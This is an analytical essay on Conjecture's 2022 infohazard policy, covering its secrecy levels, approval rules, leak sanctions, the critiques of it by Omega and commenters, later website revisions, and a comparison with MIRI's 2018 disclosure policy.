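A commenter from Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, thought this would leave Leahy with nobody to talk to about the company's strategy as a whole. The commenter found secrecy a personal burden and had no general solution to it, but suggested that two people should know all the secrets. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, adding a second person would lower the chance that each secret is kept from 74 to 70 percent. That seems a small loss of secrecy in exchange for having someone who can tell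 the chief executive that his plan is wrong.

Conjecture also claimed that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and it thought the whole expected value of these ideas lay in sharing them.

The number is rhetorical, but the general point is plausible. Most research ideas solve nothing by themselves, and many become useful when a colleague combines them with something else. But an idea can also lead the person who had it to a better one, so it keeps at least some of its value even if it is never shared.

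Conjecture does not say how widely people have to share an idea to get the benefit. Keeping an idea in a silo loses little of the benefit if four teammates can supply most of the useful reactions, but loses most of it if those reactions tend to come from strangers stuck on related problems. Phang and colleagues describe strangers helping in this way at EleutherAI, but their evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who believed in the approach.

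The claim also does not show that it is safe to share ideas that are not solutions. Capabilities researchers can combine partial ideas too, so a half-formed idea that is useless to the person who had it could still be what another laboratory was missing. Conjecture's own examples of infohazards include a theory that merely leads to techniques for faster training.

If Conjecture is right that most ideas are valuable only when people share them, however, keeping harmless ideas secret loses much of their value. The company chose to close off whole projects because staff can keep track of a few large secrets more easily than many small ones, and it accepted that this would withhold more than necessary. Suppose a secret project produces 100 ideas, two of which could speed up AGI. Secrecy keeps the other 98 from everyone outside the team, and by Conjecture's estimate about 97 of them are valuable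 only when shared. The two dangerous ideas could still justify the secrecy if a leak would be catastrophic. Teams can clear particular facts for a wider audience, so the actual loss depends on how often busy researchers make the effort to do so.

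## Conjecture's rules for secret, private and public projects

The rules apply to Conjecture's employees, interns and collaborators, but not to anything they discussed before the policy existed. Conjecture wrote the rules mainly to prevent accidental leaks. It left defense against spies to other policies and did not publish its security procedures.

An invented project shows how the rules work together. Ruth leads a public interpretability project at Conjecture, with Daniel and Ines. They are studying when each part of a neural network finishes learning and have built a tool that detects it. Ines tries switching off training for the finished parts. On small networks, this cuts the cost of training by a third without reducing accuracy. Nobody knows whether it would work on large networks.

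### What counts as an infohazard

Conjecture gave its staff five examples of leaks that they should presume to be hazardous:

1. code that trains networks faster
2. a new technique that trains networks faster
3. a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for training networks faster
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so

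Ines has a new technique and the code for it, so her result is clearly on the list. It would stay there even if Daniel found an old, little-read paper proposing the same technique, because only Conjecture's staff would know that a laboratory had tried it and seen it work. Conjecture included published techniques because its interest in them would draw attention to harmful ideas.

These last two examples are hard to apply literally. Any company that trains neural networks uses published methods to train them efficiently, and most of those methods are routine. Under a literal reading, an employee who mentioned one of them to a friend would be leaking a presumed infohazard. Conjecture presumably expected its staff to use common sense.

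One reader complained that Conjecture had published a process but very little guidance on which ideas are infohazardous and why. Apart from the five examples, the policy seemed to leave the decision to project leads and the infohazard coordinator. The reader wondered whether Conjecture had written fuller criteria and was keeping them secret.

The complaint is mostly fair. Ruth's team would want to know how large a saving has to be before it matters, whether a result on small networks counts, and whether it is worth hiding something that another laboratory will find within a year. The published rules don't help with any of this. Conjecture admitted that some infohazards do far more damage than others and that people usually can't predict which ones will. It planned to write better guidelines for classifying projects after a few months' trial. Very specific criteria might have been hazardous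 themselves, because a list of the research directions that worried Conjecture would help anyone looking for a faster way to train networks. But general guidance on size, scale and novelty would have revealed almost nothing.

Without such guidance, staff could treat the same idea inconsistently. Conjecture was more relaxed about conversations than about new projects, so staff could openly discuss a helpful alignment idea with a 1 percent chance of improving capabilities until somebody proposed a project to test it. That project would have to start as secret.

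### The three levels

Secret information is only for named individuals, who may include people outside Conjecture. Everything related to a secret project is secret unless the project's members have cleared it for wider sharing.

Private information is shared within groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of two organizations. Conjecture let the boundaries of these groups be vague because it had no time to track every conversation. Staff may not put private information in papers or on public forums. They may discuss it in a chat channel only if the channel is small and protected enough that it is clear who can read it. Conjecture advised staff to use this level sparingly and to make information secret or public where they could.

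Staff can share public information with anyone, but they still have to judge how prominently to announce it. Conjecture noted that a post on the Alignment Forum is public but is not a press release. It also told staff to assume that they could never take back anything they made public.

The company applied these levels to repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and its history), projects and single ideas. Ideas are the hardest to control because people carry them from one conversation to the next. Staff were therefore to attach an idea to a project or repository where possible and restrict access to that. Ines's trick comes with code, so it is easy to handle this way.

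### Opening a secret project

Ines should treat her result as infohazardous until she has checked with Ruth. Ruth then meets Connor Leahy, the infohazard coordinator, and they discuss what information the project covers, in what form it exists, who knows about it and who should know, and which level it needs. The information includes the method, the measurements and Conjecture's interest in them. It exists as code and as a graph that Ines saved in a shared folder. The three researchers know about it, and so does Oscar, an engineer who happened to open the graph. Ruth proposes to make the project secret.

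Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy will almost certainly accept. If he wants to refuse, he has to show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. A nervous junior employee can therefore get a result protected without winning an argument. But nobody has to show that the result is dangerous, and a team needs much more agreement to end the secrecy than to begin it.

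The team then writes an access document, which lists everyone who knows and any facts they may share more widely. It names Ruth, Daniel, Ines, Oscar and Leahy. The team moves the code and the graph into a folder that only these five can open. Conjecture considered the access document necessary for coordination but called it a minor security hazard, presumably because a thief who found it would know whom to target.

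Project leaders were to check these documents every quarter, when the whole company would also meet to discuss the policy. This was an improvement on MIRI's 2018 announcement, which had included no scheduled review. But the quarterly check covered the names and the cleared facts, and Conjecture did not require teams to ask whether a project still needed to be secret.

Clearing a fact, which Conjecture called "whitelisting", requires written agreement from the people who know the secret. Ruth's colleagues will soon wonder why her public project has fallen behind, so the team might clear the statement that she is busy with other work until October. The statement would then be private, meaning the team could share it with the rest of Conjecture but not post it online.

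Leahy has to follow the same rule, so he can notice duplicated work more easily than he can explain it to the people about to do it. If another team proposed to study when parts of a network finish learning, he would know that Ines had already done much of the work. He could not tell them unless her project approved the disclosure or admitted one of them. He could steer them towards something else, though probably without giving his real reason.

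Conjecture also wanted the coordinator to keep track of what the company was working on and what it was deliberately avoiding. If Leahy could not do the job, it would pass to Gabriel Alfour, then to Sid Black, and then to a colleague identified in the policy only as Adam. But a successor might struggle to find the projects, because only a project's members can open the folder with its access document, and ideally nobody else knows how many secret projects there are. If Leahy left suddenly, Alfour might have to ask people across the company about their secret projects, unless Conjecture had an unpublished arrangement for this. The Lightcone commenter's proposal that two people should know every secret would solve this problem too.

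### Working on a need-to-know basis

Once the project is secret, Ines must consider whether a colleague needs to know a detail before she mentions it. She may generally tell others that she works on secret projects, but nothing more. This is looser than the MIRI rule Jessica Taylor remembered, under which researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were doing.

By default, the team should also discuss the project aloud and keep it out of messages and documents where possible. Conjecture recognized that writing is better for coordination, because many people can easily read the same text. But writing leaves traces, often without the writer's knowledge. The company warned that Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so a reader may be able to recover deleted passages. On the rare occasions when staff had to send a document to another organization, they were to give named people a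 view-only copy with no access to its history.

Ines has to write code, but the explanation of why it works might exist only in conversation. This makes it harder for a new member to catch up, or for anyone to check later what the team tried. It may also slow the team's thinking, since MIRI's researchers found that writing up logical induction made them less confused about it.

The rules are especially awkward at conferences. Ines might meet a stranger at a coffee break who describes an idea very close to hers, and she might never see that person again. Conjecture advises that even then she may not discuss her project or any related ideas, though she may find out how far the stranger has got. Conjecture considered the delay useful. The advice lets its staff learn from other researchers without sharing anything in return, and researchers who know this may become less willing to talk to them.

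If Ines instead hears someone describing a similar idea in public, she should try to warn them only if she is sure she can do so without revealing anything. Otherwise she should go to Ruth and Leahy first. Conjecture also asked for extra care around capabilities engineers, executives, public figures and people with a history of spreading infohazards, even when the conversation is about something else.

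### Honesty about having secrets

Conjecture wanted its staff to practice "meta-honesty". They should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should acknowledge that they follow a policy of hiding some things and explain why. In a separate, non-binding list of recommended practices kept with the policy, Conjecture advises staff to avoid implying that infohazards exist. According to the list, openly refusing to answer is sometimes best, but talking about other work is usually easier and safer.

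The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as staff distinguish between volunteering a fact and answering a question. People rarely ask the direct question. A researcher from another organization is more likely to ask Ines what she is working on. In Conjecture's own version of this scenario, she should describe the public projects, and she may add that there are also private and secret ones that staff do not discuss. If she leaves that out, the researcher may wrongly assume that the public projects take up her whole week, even though everything she said was true.

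Messinger and Critch offer a standard for such cases in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*. They compare a person or organization to an onion whose layers may each hide what is inside but should not mislead anyone about it. Someone who gets further in may learn new things but should not be shocked by the kind of thing that was hidden. For example, a person passes the test by saying they usually keep their health private and later telling a closer friend that they have gout and diabetes.

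Conjecture does well on this test because it published its policy. A new employee who discovered a secret project on faster training would have no reason to be shocked. Ines's answer is also acceptable if the researcher knows about the policy, but if they have never heard of it, changing the subject comes close to misleading them.

Refusing to answer can also give secrets away if only the people who have secrets refuse. *Meta-Honesty*, a LessWrong essay on difficult cases of honesty, discusses a remedy called Glomarization, which means consistently declining to confirm or deny something. Someone who never says which submarines carry nuclear weapons reveals nothing about any particular submarine. Conjecture partly adopted this approach by allowing staff to mention its secret projects even if they work on none. But it left this optional, and it let people admit to being on a secret project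 themselves. If one team becomes evasive while the rest of the company talks freely, an attentive visitor could guess which team has something to hide. It would be more honest, and probably safer, for everyone at Conjecture to say that the company has projects it doesn't discuss and that nobody says who is on them.

Another reader of the policy suggested that teams prepare and rehearse statements about their work. Several people who knew the secret could check beforehand what each statement might reveal, which is much easier than doing so during a conversation. The reader admitted that a collection of such statements would be highly sensitive and that the company would have to lock it away.

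### Adding an outside researcher

Ines now wants to add Karim, who works at another alignment organization and can test the method on larger networks. Any member may propose a new person, but Ines has to discuss it with Ruth, then tell all the other members and give them a chance to object. Daniel objects because he thinks Karim talks too much, so Leahy makes the final decision. If nobody had objected, Leahy could still have refused, but Conjecture expected him to do that only if he had private information that made Karim a bad choice.

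One member's objection leads to a ruling and does not automatically keep the newcomer out. This seems reasonable for a decision a team may have to make several times, though Daniel might have to keep working with someone he doesn't trust.

Adding Karim to the list will probably add someone else too, because when two organizations collaborate on a secret project, the coordinator of each has access to it. The list would then grow from five people to seven. Conjecture also has less power over the newcomers. It asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy, but that clause does not mention collaborators, and Conjecture cannot dismiss another organization's employee. Unless it drew up a separate contract, it would have to rely on Karim's employer and on his concern for his reputation.

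Leahy could hold up the project just by being busy. The Lightcone commenter thought this usually happens when someone has great power over a project but is not in constant contact with it, and suggested deadlines for the coordinator. The coordinator would answer a question about sharing private information the same day, ideally within three hours, answer a request to add a collaborator to a secret project within two days, and give his view on a change of level within five working days. The commenter expected that without such limits, teams would put off bringing people in and then wonder why a project had finished two months late. Conjecture's published rules included no deadlines. The delay would be particularly wasteful for Ruth's team, because only Karim can find out whether the result is dangerous enough to need this protection.

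### From secret to private to public

Karim's tests show that the saving shrinks as networks grow and almost disappears on the largest. The team concludes that the trick is harmless and that the tool behind it could be useful to alignment researchers. They want to share the work with everyone at both organizations and then publish it. Conjecture set different conditions for each change of level.

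| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | All members of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | All members of the project and a strong majority of the outside trusted sources |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead |
| Public to private | Conjecture advises against this change |

Conjecture does not say whether Oscar, who knows the secret but does no work on it, counts as a member of the project. If everyone on the list counts, seven people have to agree before the work can become private. One reader noticed that agreement gets harder as more people learn a secret, and wanted the number of people required to agree to grow more slowly than the group. The Lightcone commenter opposed consensus in any organization that needs to move fast, and preferred to let one person decide or, failing that, to let some fixed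 number of people overrule the decision.

If, hypothetically, each of the seven has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to release a harmless result, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is only 48 percent. If it took two objections to stop a release, the chance of release would rise to 85 percent, but more dangerous results would also be released. If each person has a 50 percent chance of failing to see that a result is dangerous, it would be released less than 1 percent of the time under unanimity and about 6 percent of the time under the two-objection rule. Unanimity is therefore defensible where a leak could be catastrophic. It is harder to defend for large groups, which are the least likely to agree unanimously even though their secrets are the most likely to have leaked already.

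All seven agree, and the access document now lists the two organizations as the groups allowed to know about the project. Before Ines tells someone new at Karim's organization about it, she has to check whether anyone there has already heard about it, talk to the person about infohazards in general and make clear which groups have access. She then tells her colleagues at Conjecture that she has shared it.

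To publish, the members must all agree again and consult the trusted sources. Because two organizations are involved, they should also have at least one person whom both trust to adjudicate. In July 2022, Conjecture gave four examples of people it was considering as trusted sources: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Conjecture wrote that it was still contacting people and would add them once they confirmed.

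Conjecture does not appear to have published a confirmed list of outside reviewers. In August 2026 its website still had the notice about contacting people. The version of the rules that Conjecture posted without the notes requires the same outside approval but names nobody. The company may have chosen reviewers privately. If it did not, Ruth's team could not complete the last step as written.

The Lightcone commenter thought consulting outsiders tends to take months when people expect it to take days, and suggested that reviewers agree in advance to vote within, for example, one month of a request. Reviewers would also have to learn about the result to judge it, so more people would know it while it was still private. Conjecture did not define a "strong majority" or explain what would stop reviewers from disclosing the result.

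Independent reviewers could still catch a danger that an enthusiastic team had missed. They would not reduce excessive secrecy, because they would see only work that a team already wanted to publish. They also would not see projects that Ruth and Leahy had classed as public at the start. Much therefore depends on that first conversation between two people from the same company.

The team could do little if it later realized that the method was dangerous. Conjecture allowed a public project to become secret only when the information was particularly sensitive, and warned that hiding it might attract attention. To make a private project secret, Conjecture wanted to contact everyone with access where feasible, have them read the policy and add their names to the list.

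### Leaks and dismissal

Under the policy, Conjecture immediately dismisses anyone who leaks an infohazard on purpose, including its most senior leaders. Leahy, the chief executive, decides whether a leak was intentional, and he must be open about the process with everyone who knows the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, Alfour decides. Because that decision would be so serious, Conjecture might also bring in outside reviewers from among the trusted sources. Conjecture hasn't published a list of these sources, so outsiders can't tell who the reviewers would be.

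If Daniel accidentally reveals something to a friend over dinner and realizes it on the way home, he should tell Ruth and Leahy before he goes back to the friend. Conjecture's reason was that such cases vary too much for a single rule. A hurried request to keep quiet might also convince the friend that the remark was important.

The company promised to be especially lenient in the first months, because it wanted staff to report mistakes quickly so that it could improve the rules. Leniency seems the better choice for a policy concerned mainly with accidents, since people who feared for their jobs after every slip would hide their mistakes, and nobody could limit the damage. It does give someone who leaked on purpose an excuse, and Leahy may have little evidence of their intent.

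### The strain of keeping secrets

Conjecture warned its staff that secret work could take an emotional toll. The staff were generally young and mostly immigrants, and much of their socializing with colleagues consisted of talking about projects. Conjecture wrote that staff should embrace the difficulty, that trying to ease it might make things worse, and that by default the company should avoid employing people who find secrets hard to keep. But it also admitted that it could not be perfectly selective, and that most people cannot predict how well they would cope.

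Conjecture listed circumstances that make a leak more likely. Several apply to Ines: her main project is secret, it might run for a long time, and her closest friend at work is not on the project's list. It also mentioned personality, life events, and frightening projects, whether or not the danger is obvious.

Conjecture was considering several ways to help, but did not promise any of them. It could give everyone at least some work outside the secret projects, form secret teams from people who were already very open with each other, or add a trusted person to a project for emotional support. That person would know roughly what the project was about but none of the technical details. Adding them would put another name on the access document, and the team might also need their agreement before it could release anything.

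Conjecture tried to keep access to information from becoming a sign of status, since a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. Two employees, Rachel and Chris, volunteered to hear concerns that people did not want to take to the founders. An employee could presumably tell either of them how she felt, but not what she was working on unless that person was on the list of people allowed to know.

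Ines might hesitate to go even to them. Conjecture had told its staff that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, and that it would rather not employ people who struggle with secrets. Both statements may be reasonable, but after reading them she could easily conclude that admitting to strain would make her look like a security risk. She might then hide the strain too, and Conjecture would learn of the problem only after she had told someone outside the company.

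## What Conjecture and its critics later said

Conjecture's founders published a review of their first eight months on 23 November 2022, four months after the infohazard policy. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, concluded that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The following June, two anonymous critics judged the research similarly and doubted that anyone could rely on the company's secrecy policy.

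### The November 2022 retrospective

The founders reviewed their projects one by one. The interpretability team had worked on the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron represents. The team proposed studying polytopes instead, which are regions of the network's internal activity where the network computes one linear function, and found less of this mixing in them than in neurons. But Conjecture called the current practical value of the work "negligible" because the finding did not let researchers do anything new.

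Conjecture's most popular post, on "simulators", described language models as systems that can imitate many characters and processes, depending on the text they are given. More experienced alignment researchers told the company they did not find this helpful, since they already had their own intuitions about such models. The company also ran Refine, an incubator for five independent researchers. Refine helped them understand the field but did not produce the radically different research plans Conjecture had wanted, and the company had no plans to repeat it. Conjecture's support for two training programs in London went better, though the founders did not count that as direct progress on alignment.

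Conjecture wrote that its research had found no new way to make networks more interpretable, and it made no exception for secret work. If that statement covered all its research, the secret projects had not solved the problem either. But Conjecture referred to "most" of its efforts, so a secret project may have partly succeeded, and the policy would have prevented Conjecture from describing it.

Conjecture blamed its slow progress on perfectionism rather than secrecy. Staff had spent months polishing a few large pieces of work, partly to avoid embarrassing themselves and partly because they thought it would help raise money. The company had approached established alignment funders first, which took up far more of its senior researchers' time than it expected. It then spent a few more months making its research easier for funders to follow.

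Conjecture's remedy was to work in much shorter cycles and publish sooner, including imperfect and "sometimes even stupid" work. It estimated that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. Other interpretability researchers had also convinced Conjecture that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of useful knowledge. The promise to publish faster excluded infohazardous information, which would stay in its silos.

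In a comment, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly agreed with the new approach. He thought he could often find something worth a rough blog post in a day, and that groups outside academia were well placed to share such results because most of their staff were not building academic careers. Alex Flint was more doubtful. He thought people who had made real progress on alignment had mostly done so by concentrating on the problem for a long time, and he asked how Conjecture would decide what to work on in a two-week sprint. Ben Pace, who had urged the company to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them, was glad it had and wanted it to publish more.

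The new approach relied on outside criticism to catch weak ideas early, but secret projects could not get that criticism. A team working in isolation could still spend six months on something like polytopes before anyone told them it had no practical use. Conjecture did not propose another way to get quick criticism of secret work.

### What the retrospective left out about secrecy

The retrospective covers the infohazard policy in one short paragraph. Conjecture had made the policy binding on all its employees, and many people and organizations had expressed support for it. But no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted one privately. Developers kept releasing new state-of-the-art systems and showed no sign of slowing down.

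The policy did poorly on one of its aims, letting researchers from different organizations talk more freely under shared rules. Five organizations with compatible policies would have made ten pairs that could do this, but Conjecture had at best one partner, and it did not report whether the two had shared anything.

The continuing releases are much weaker evidence about the policy, which was meant to stop Conjecture from contributing to faster progress. A small company could fully achieve that while larger ones carried on. A skeptic could still argue that if capabilities were advancing this quickly anyway, one more leaked training trick would have made little difference. Whether that's true depends on how good Conjecture's secret ideas were, which outsiders don't know.

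Conjecture published no measurements of how secrecy helped or hurt its work. It estimated that fundraising had led to "a few months" of badly directed research, but gave no comparable figure for the time staff spent handling access documents, waiting for the infohazard coordinator or repeating each other's work. It did not report whether anyone had leaked anything, or whether staff found the rules hard to live with. Publishing some figures would have conflicted with the policy, which is meant to keep even the number of secret projects from anyone who does not need to know it. But an anonymous staff survey or a rough count of hours would have revealed nothing about the research.

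The quarterly policy reviews were an obvious source for such information. The first should have taken place by about the end of October, but the retrospective does not mention it. The retrospective's only hint of a cost is the security lead position in the list of open jobs at the end.

### Judging work that outsiders cannot see

In June 2023, two people writing as Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the second in a series about organizations that had received more than $10 million a year. One was a technical AI safety researcher with over four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing the critique would hurt them professionally. They sent Conjecture a draft and published its full reply.

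Omega thought Conjecture's public research was poor, and doubted that all of it combined would meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a conference paper. Omega acknowledged that Conjecture might have withheld other research under its infohazard policy, but in effect gave no credit for it. Conjecture had raised about $10 million and had at least 22 staff, and Omega wanted to see high-quality results before anyone gave the company more money.

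The problem was most serious for Conjecture's new main project, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build systems of limited ability that reason in a recognizably human way. Conjecture withheld details of the plan under its policy. Omega thought the project looked extremely ambitious, and wrote that Conjecture had not answered readers who asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it. Omega suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail except where it had a specific infohazard in mind, and share the rest with a few trusted researchers.

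Conjecture's policy already planned for consulting trusted outsiders, but only about whether private work was safe to publish. Omega wanted them to judge the quality of the work too. This would have taken fairly little extra work, since a reviewer has to understand a project to assess its dangers anyway. It would have helped most with projects that Conjecture never intended to publish, which these outsiders would otherwise not see.

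Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. It objected that the critique did not engage with its current direction. Omega answered that there was little public information about that direction. Conjecture had a fair complaint about critics who dwelt on abandoned projects, but it had chosen to withhold the details they needed to discuss its current direction.

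Some commenters defended Conjecture more fully than it had defended itself. One argued that the company was looking for a rare, large success, so most of its projects were bound to fail, and that readers should judge its way of working instead of its early results. After the retrospective, he wrote, Conjecture had moved to short sprints and published findings clearly labelled as preliminary. He said two of these had persuaded several independent researchers he knew to change what they worked on. If he was right, Conjecture kept its promise to publish faster. But Omega thought Conjecture's bar for publishing was too low and complained of isolated observations that nobody had followed up.

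The commenter's argument works better for an open organization than for a secretive one. To judge how a group works, an outsider needs to see how it chooses projects, tests ideas and drops the ones that fail. Conjecture's policy hides all of this for secret projects. Another commenter replied that funders need a positive reason to expect a particular team to succeed. Omega's conclusion about funding did not require showing that the hidden research was bad, because a funder can reasonably decline to pay for work when there is no evidence that it is good.

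A third commenter, who had known some of Conjecture's founders at EleutherAI, thought only a few of the company's public posts were as good as he had expected. He did not know whether to blame the restrictive information policy, the usual startup troubles or the difficulty of the research.

Former employees could help to answer that question, but the discussion included their views only second-hand. The commenter who defended Conjecture's way of working had asked several current and former staff about it, and they told him that Conjecture was a better place to prepare for a career in alignment than, for example, a team at Google working on something else. He did not report what they thought about the secrecy. Omega noted that the two people behind the simulators post had left in late 2022, and that many interpretability researchers had left after the company turned to cognitive emulation.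 This suggests that they disagreed with the new direction, though they may also have wanted to publish more freely.

### A policy that the company can change

Omega called the rules a fairly standard way of dividing up research, similar to arrangements at hedge funds and in classified projects, and denied that they showed any research ability. But it also thought the policy was among the most restrictive at any AI company, and stricter than it would recommend.

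Omega's main objection was that nothing forced Conjecture to keep the policy. As far as Omega knew, either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the company's owners could overturn it. The founders held most of the voting shares, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. If the investors wanted products that depended on a secret technique, the people who had written the policy could drop it.

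In the discussion under the critique, Omega wrote that the policy had no legal force. This is mostly right, but Conjecture asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy, so an employee who leaked a secret might have broken a contract as well as the policy. Such agreements would not normally stop the company from releasing its own information, or give an outsider any way to object if it did.

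Commercial pressure was a realistic worry. In the retrospective, Conjecture announced a separate product arm, Lemma Labs, and regretted not turning to products and venture capital sooner. It promised not to build systems beyond the state of the art for the sake of its products, but this was another promise that only Conjecture could enforce. Pace replied to Leahy and colleagues that selling products might be the beginning of the end. He thought becoming profitable could take three to five years of concentrated effort, and that this would take time away from alignment. By June 2023 Conjecture was selling a transcription tool, and Omega guessed that about a third of the team worked on products.

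Omega proposed "springing governance", in which voting control passes to an independent board when a specified event occurs, such as the company's value crossing a threshold or signs appearing that AGI is close. One commenter doubted that changing the board this way would make the company more reliable. He thought that merely having an infohazard policy made Conjecture much more responsible than OpenAI or Anthropic. Omega replied that a policy without legal force was weaker than those companies' formal governance, though it was also worried about both companies.

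Conjecture's reply to the critique did not mention the infohazard policy. The company called the critique a hit piece and said it would answer in detail only if Omega rewrote it, so it may have had an answer about the policy that it did not give. It could have pointed to the reputation it had publicly staked, or to the staff who had joined because of its caution and might leave if it abandoned the policy.

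Omega believed the policy made it harder for staff to hold the company to account. Only Leahy could see every project, so employees might not know to protest or leave if the company as a whole was making AI more dangerous. Omega gave an example of each response. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military contract, after its employees protested, and some safety researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was adding to the risks. Omega admitted that it did not know how secretive Conjecture was internally, and so how serious this problem was.

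A commenter answered that the head of such a company has every reason not to help destroy the world, because he and everyone he loves live in it. This is some reassurance about Leahy's motives, but a well-meaning chief executive could still wrongly decide that a product was harmless. Under the policy, few of his colleagues would know enough to correct him.

### Leahy's move towards secrecy

Omega also doubted that the policy would last, because Leahy had changed his mind about openness before. In July 2019, as an undergraduate, he released the code he had used to train a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, along with some smaller models. He planned to release the largest model too, but others persuaded him to wait. He published it that November, a week after OpenAI released its own. In 2021 he argued that releasing large models would help alignment research, and about a year later Conjecture published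 its infohazard policy.

In the comments, Omega described this as a move from one extreme to the other, with little public explanation and no substantial new evidence. It advised readers to treat the policy as a short-term position, but added that this might not be a bad thing, since it wanted Conjecture to reveal more about cognitive emulation.

Leahy had given a short public explanation in his answers to readers when Conjecture launched. Omega itself found his arguments for releasing EleutherAI's models plausible. In its reply, Conjecture called the question nuanced and stressed that the models were small and that EleutherAI had released them "pre-Chinchilla". With Chinchilla, a 2022 model, DeepMind showed how much a model of a given size could improve with more training data. Conjecture did not spell out the argument, but it presumably meant that small models had seemed less important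 before that result.

His position on releasing models is therefore more consistent than Omega suggested. In 2019 he held back his largest model until OpenAI had released its own. EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size. His position on research conversations changed far more, from channels anyone could read to silos inside a single company. One commenter thought it unfair to count this against him, because organizations often change their policies and the commenter considered the new one safer. That is a good defense of the change, but it does not rebut Omega's prediction, because someone who has changed his mind for good reasons could do so again.

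### Confidential documents and anonymous critics

During the dispute, Conjecture wrote that in August 2022 it had privately discussed its strategy and shared documents with about 15 people who helped distribute grants, and with the team at the FTX Future Fund, a large charitable funder. It considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had undergone. It claimed that most of the critique came from those discussions, and that someone had broken a mutual promise of confidentiality.

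Omega denied this and wrote that more than 90 percent of the critique rested on public information and its own views. But it removed some figures about Conjecture's growth plans and a reference to one conversation about the company's original research priorities. Conjecture offered to publish the discussions if the other participants agreed.

These conversations were about strategy, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Conjecture shared technical infohazards. But the episode is relevant to its plan to share private research with trusted outsiders, because Conjecture relied on the threat of a ruined reputation to enforce confidentiality between organizations. Here it believed that someone had broken a confidence, but it had nobody to hold responsible because it could not tell whether one of the anonymous critics had taken part in the discussions or had received the material from someone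 who had.

Omega's anonymity caused a similar problem for readers. Omega wanted them to give Conjecture no credit for research they could not see, but some of its own most serious claims, about how Leahy presented the company to investors and officials, depended on sources it would not name. Conjecture said it could not respond properly to accusations whose details were hidden. A reply post, *against anonymous hit pieces*, accepted that anonymous criticism can be useful for whistleblowing, but argued that people have a right to face their accusers. It warned that critics could abuse anonymity when they call for an organization to stop hiring and raising money until it answers them.

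Omega later wrote that the reception had been much more critical than it expected, and that its reviewers had shared background knowledge that many commenters lacked. It had first advised people not to work at Conjecture, but within days it softened this to recommending most other AI safety organizations over Conjecture. Omega did not withdraw its criticism of the infohazard policy. That criticism is the easiest part of the critique to check, because it rests mainly on a published document and Leahy's public record.

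### The policy on Conjecture's website

Conjecture's website had a slightly different version of the policy in September 2025. It is dated July 2022, like the original, so it does not show when the company made the changes. The rules about the three levels, the access documents and outside approval are the same in both.

| Subject | Text published in July 2022 | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes over as infohazard coordinator | Four people, by first name | Holders of four jobs, from the chief executive down to the research leads |
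| Outside trusted sources | Four people under consideration | No names |
| Guidelines for classifying projects | Conjecture will improve them after some months' trial | No such promise |
| Example of a group sharing private information | Conjecture and Redwood Research | No named organization |
| Quarterly review | Yes | Yes |

A list of job titles stays up to date when people leave, which is useful at a company with high turnover. But a newly hired executive could also gain access to every secret through their position, without anyone deciding to trust them with it. Conjecture replaced first names with job titles in only one place. The section on violations still has the old list of names, so the next person in line could differ between the two lists.

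Conjecture had intended the quarterly reviews to find unclear or contradictory rules like this one. About twelve should have taken place by September 2025. The leftover list is mild evidence that the reviews were not very thorough, or that Conjecture did not copy its internal corrections to the website. Neither version includes any review's findings.

It is also unclear why the promise about guidelines is missing. Conjecture may have written better guidelines and kept them internal, or it may have given up on the idea. The website version adds nothing to help staff decide which projects should start as secret.

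The rules were still on the website more than two years after the critique, and Conjecture still displayed the original 2022 post in August 2026, although Omega had predicted that the policy might prove short-lived. These pages don't prove that staff still followed the policy. The retrospective ends in 2022 and the critique in 2023, so neither covers how many secret projects Conjecture had in 2025 and 2026, what it published in those years or whether it had released any of the work it once withheld.

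## How other alignment groups handled the same problem

Conjecture's rules are much more detailed than MIRI's, but they cover less. The table compares the policy Nate Soares announced for MIRI in November 2018 with the one Conjecture published in July 2022.

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most research results, whatever the subject | Information that could speed up AGI capabilities |
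| What staff classify | Results, as internal or released | Projects, code repositories and sometimes single ideas, as secret, private or public |
| Default | Internal | Secret, for new projects that could conceivably improve capabilities |
| Who decides on release | Not stated | All project members, plus the coordinator (secret to private) or a strong majority of outside trusted sources (private to public) |
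| Possible outside recipients | Other closed safety groups, groups committed to security and the common good, or the public | Named individuals, or whole groups such as another alignment organization |
| Sanctions | None announced | Dismissal for deliberate leaks |
| Promised reviews | None announced | Every quarter |

MIRI withheld most of its results and published a long rationale with hardly any rules. Outsiders could argue with its reasons but could not predict how it would handle a particular result. Conjecture gave a shorter rationale and a detailed procedure for one class of information. The procedure showed how a result would be handled, but outsiders had little idea which results Conjecture would consider dangerous.

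Suppose researchers discover a cheaper way to train language models and a test that detects when a model is telling users what they want to hear. Both MIRI and Conjecture would keep the training method private. MIRI would also keep the test internal until someone argued for releasing it, even though its safety benefit would be easy to state. Conjecture could publish the test from the start, unless someone thought it might conceivably help make models more capable. The two organizations would therefore handle an obvious capabilities result the same way and differ mainly over alignment results that might also improve capabilities. Other groups have also found such results the hardest to handle.

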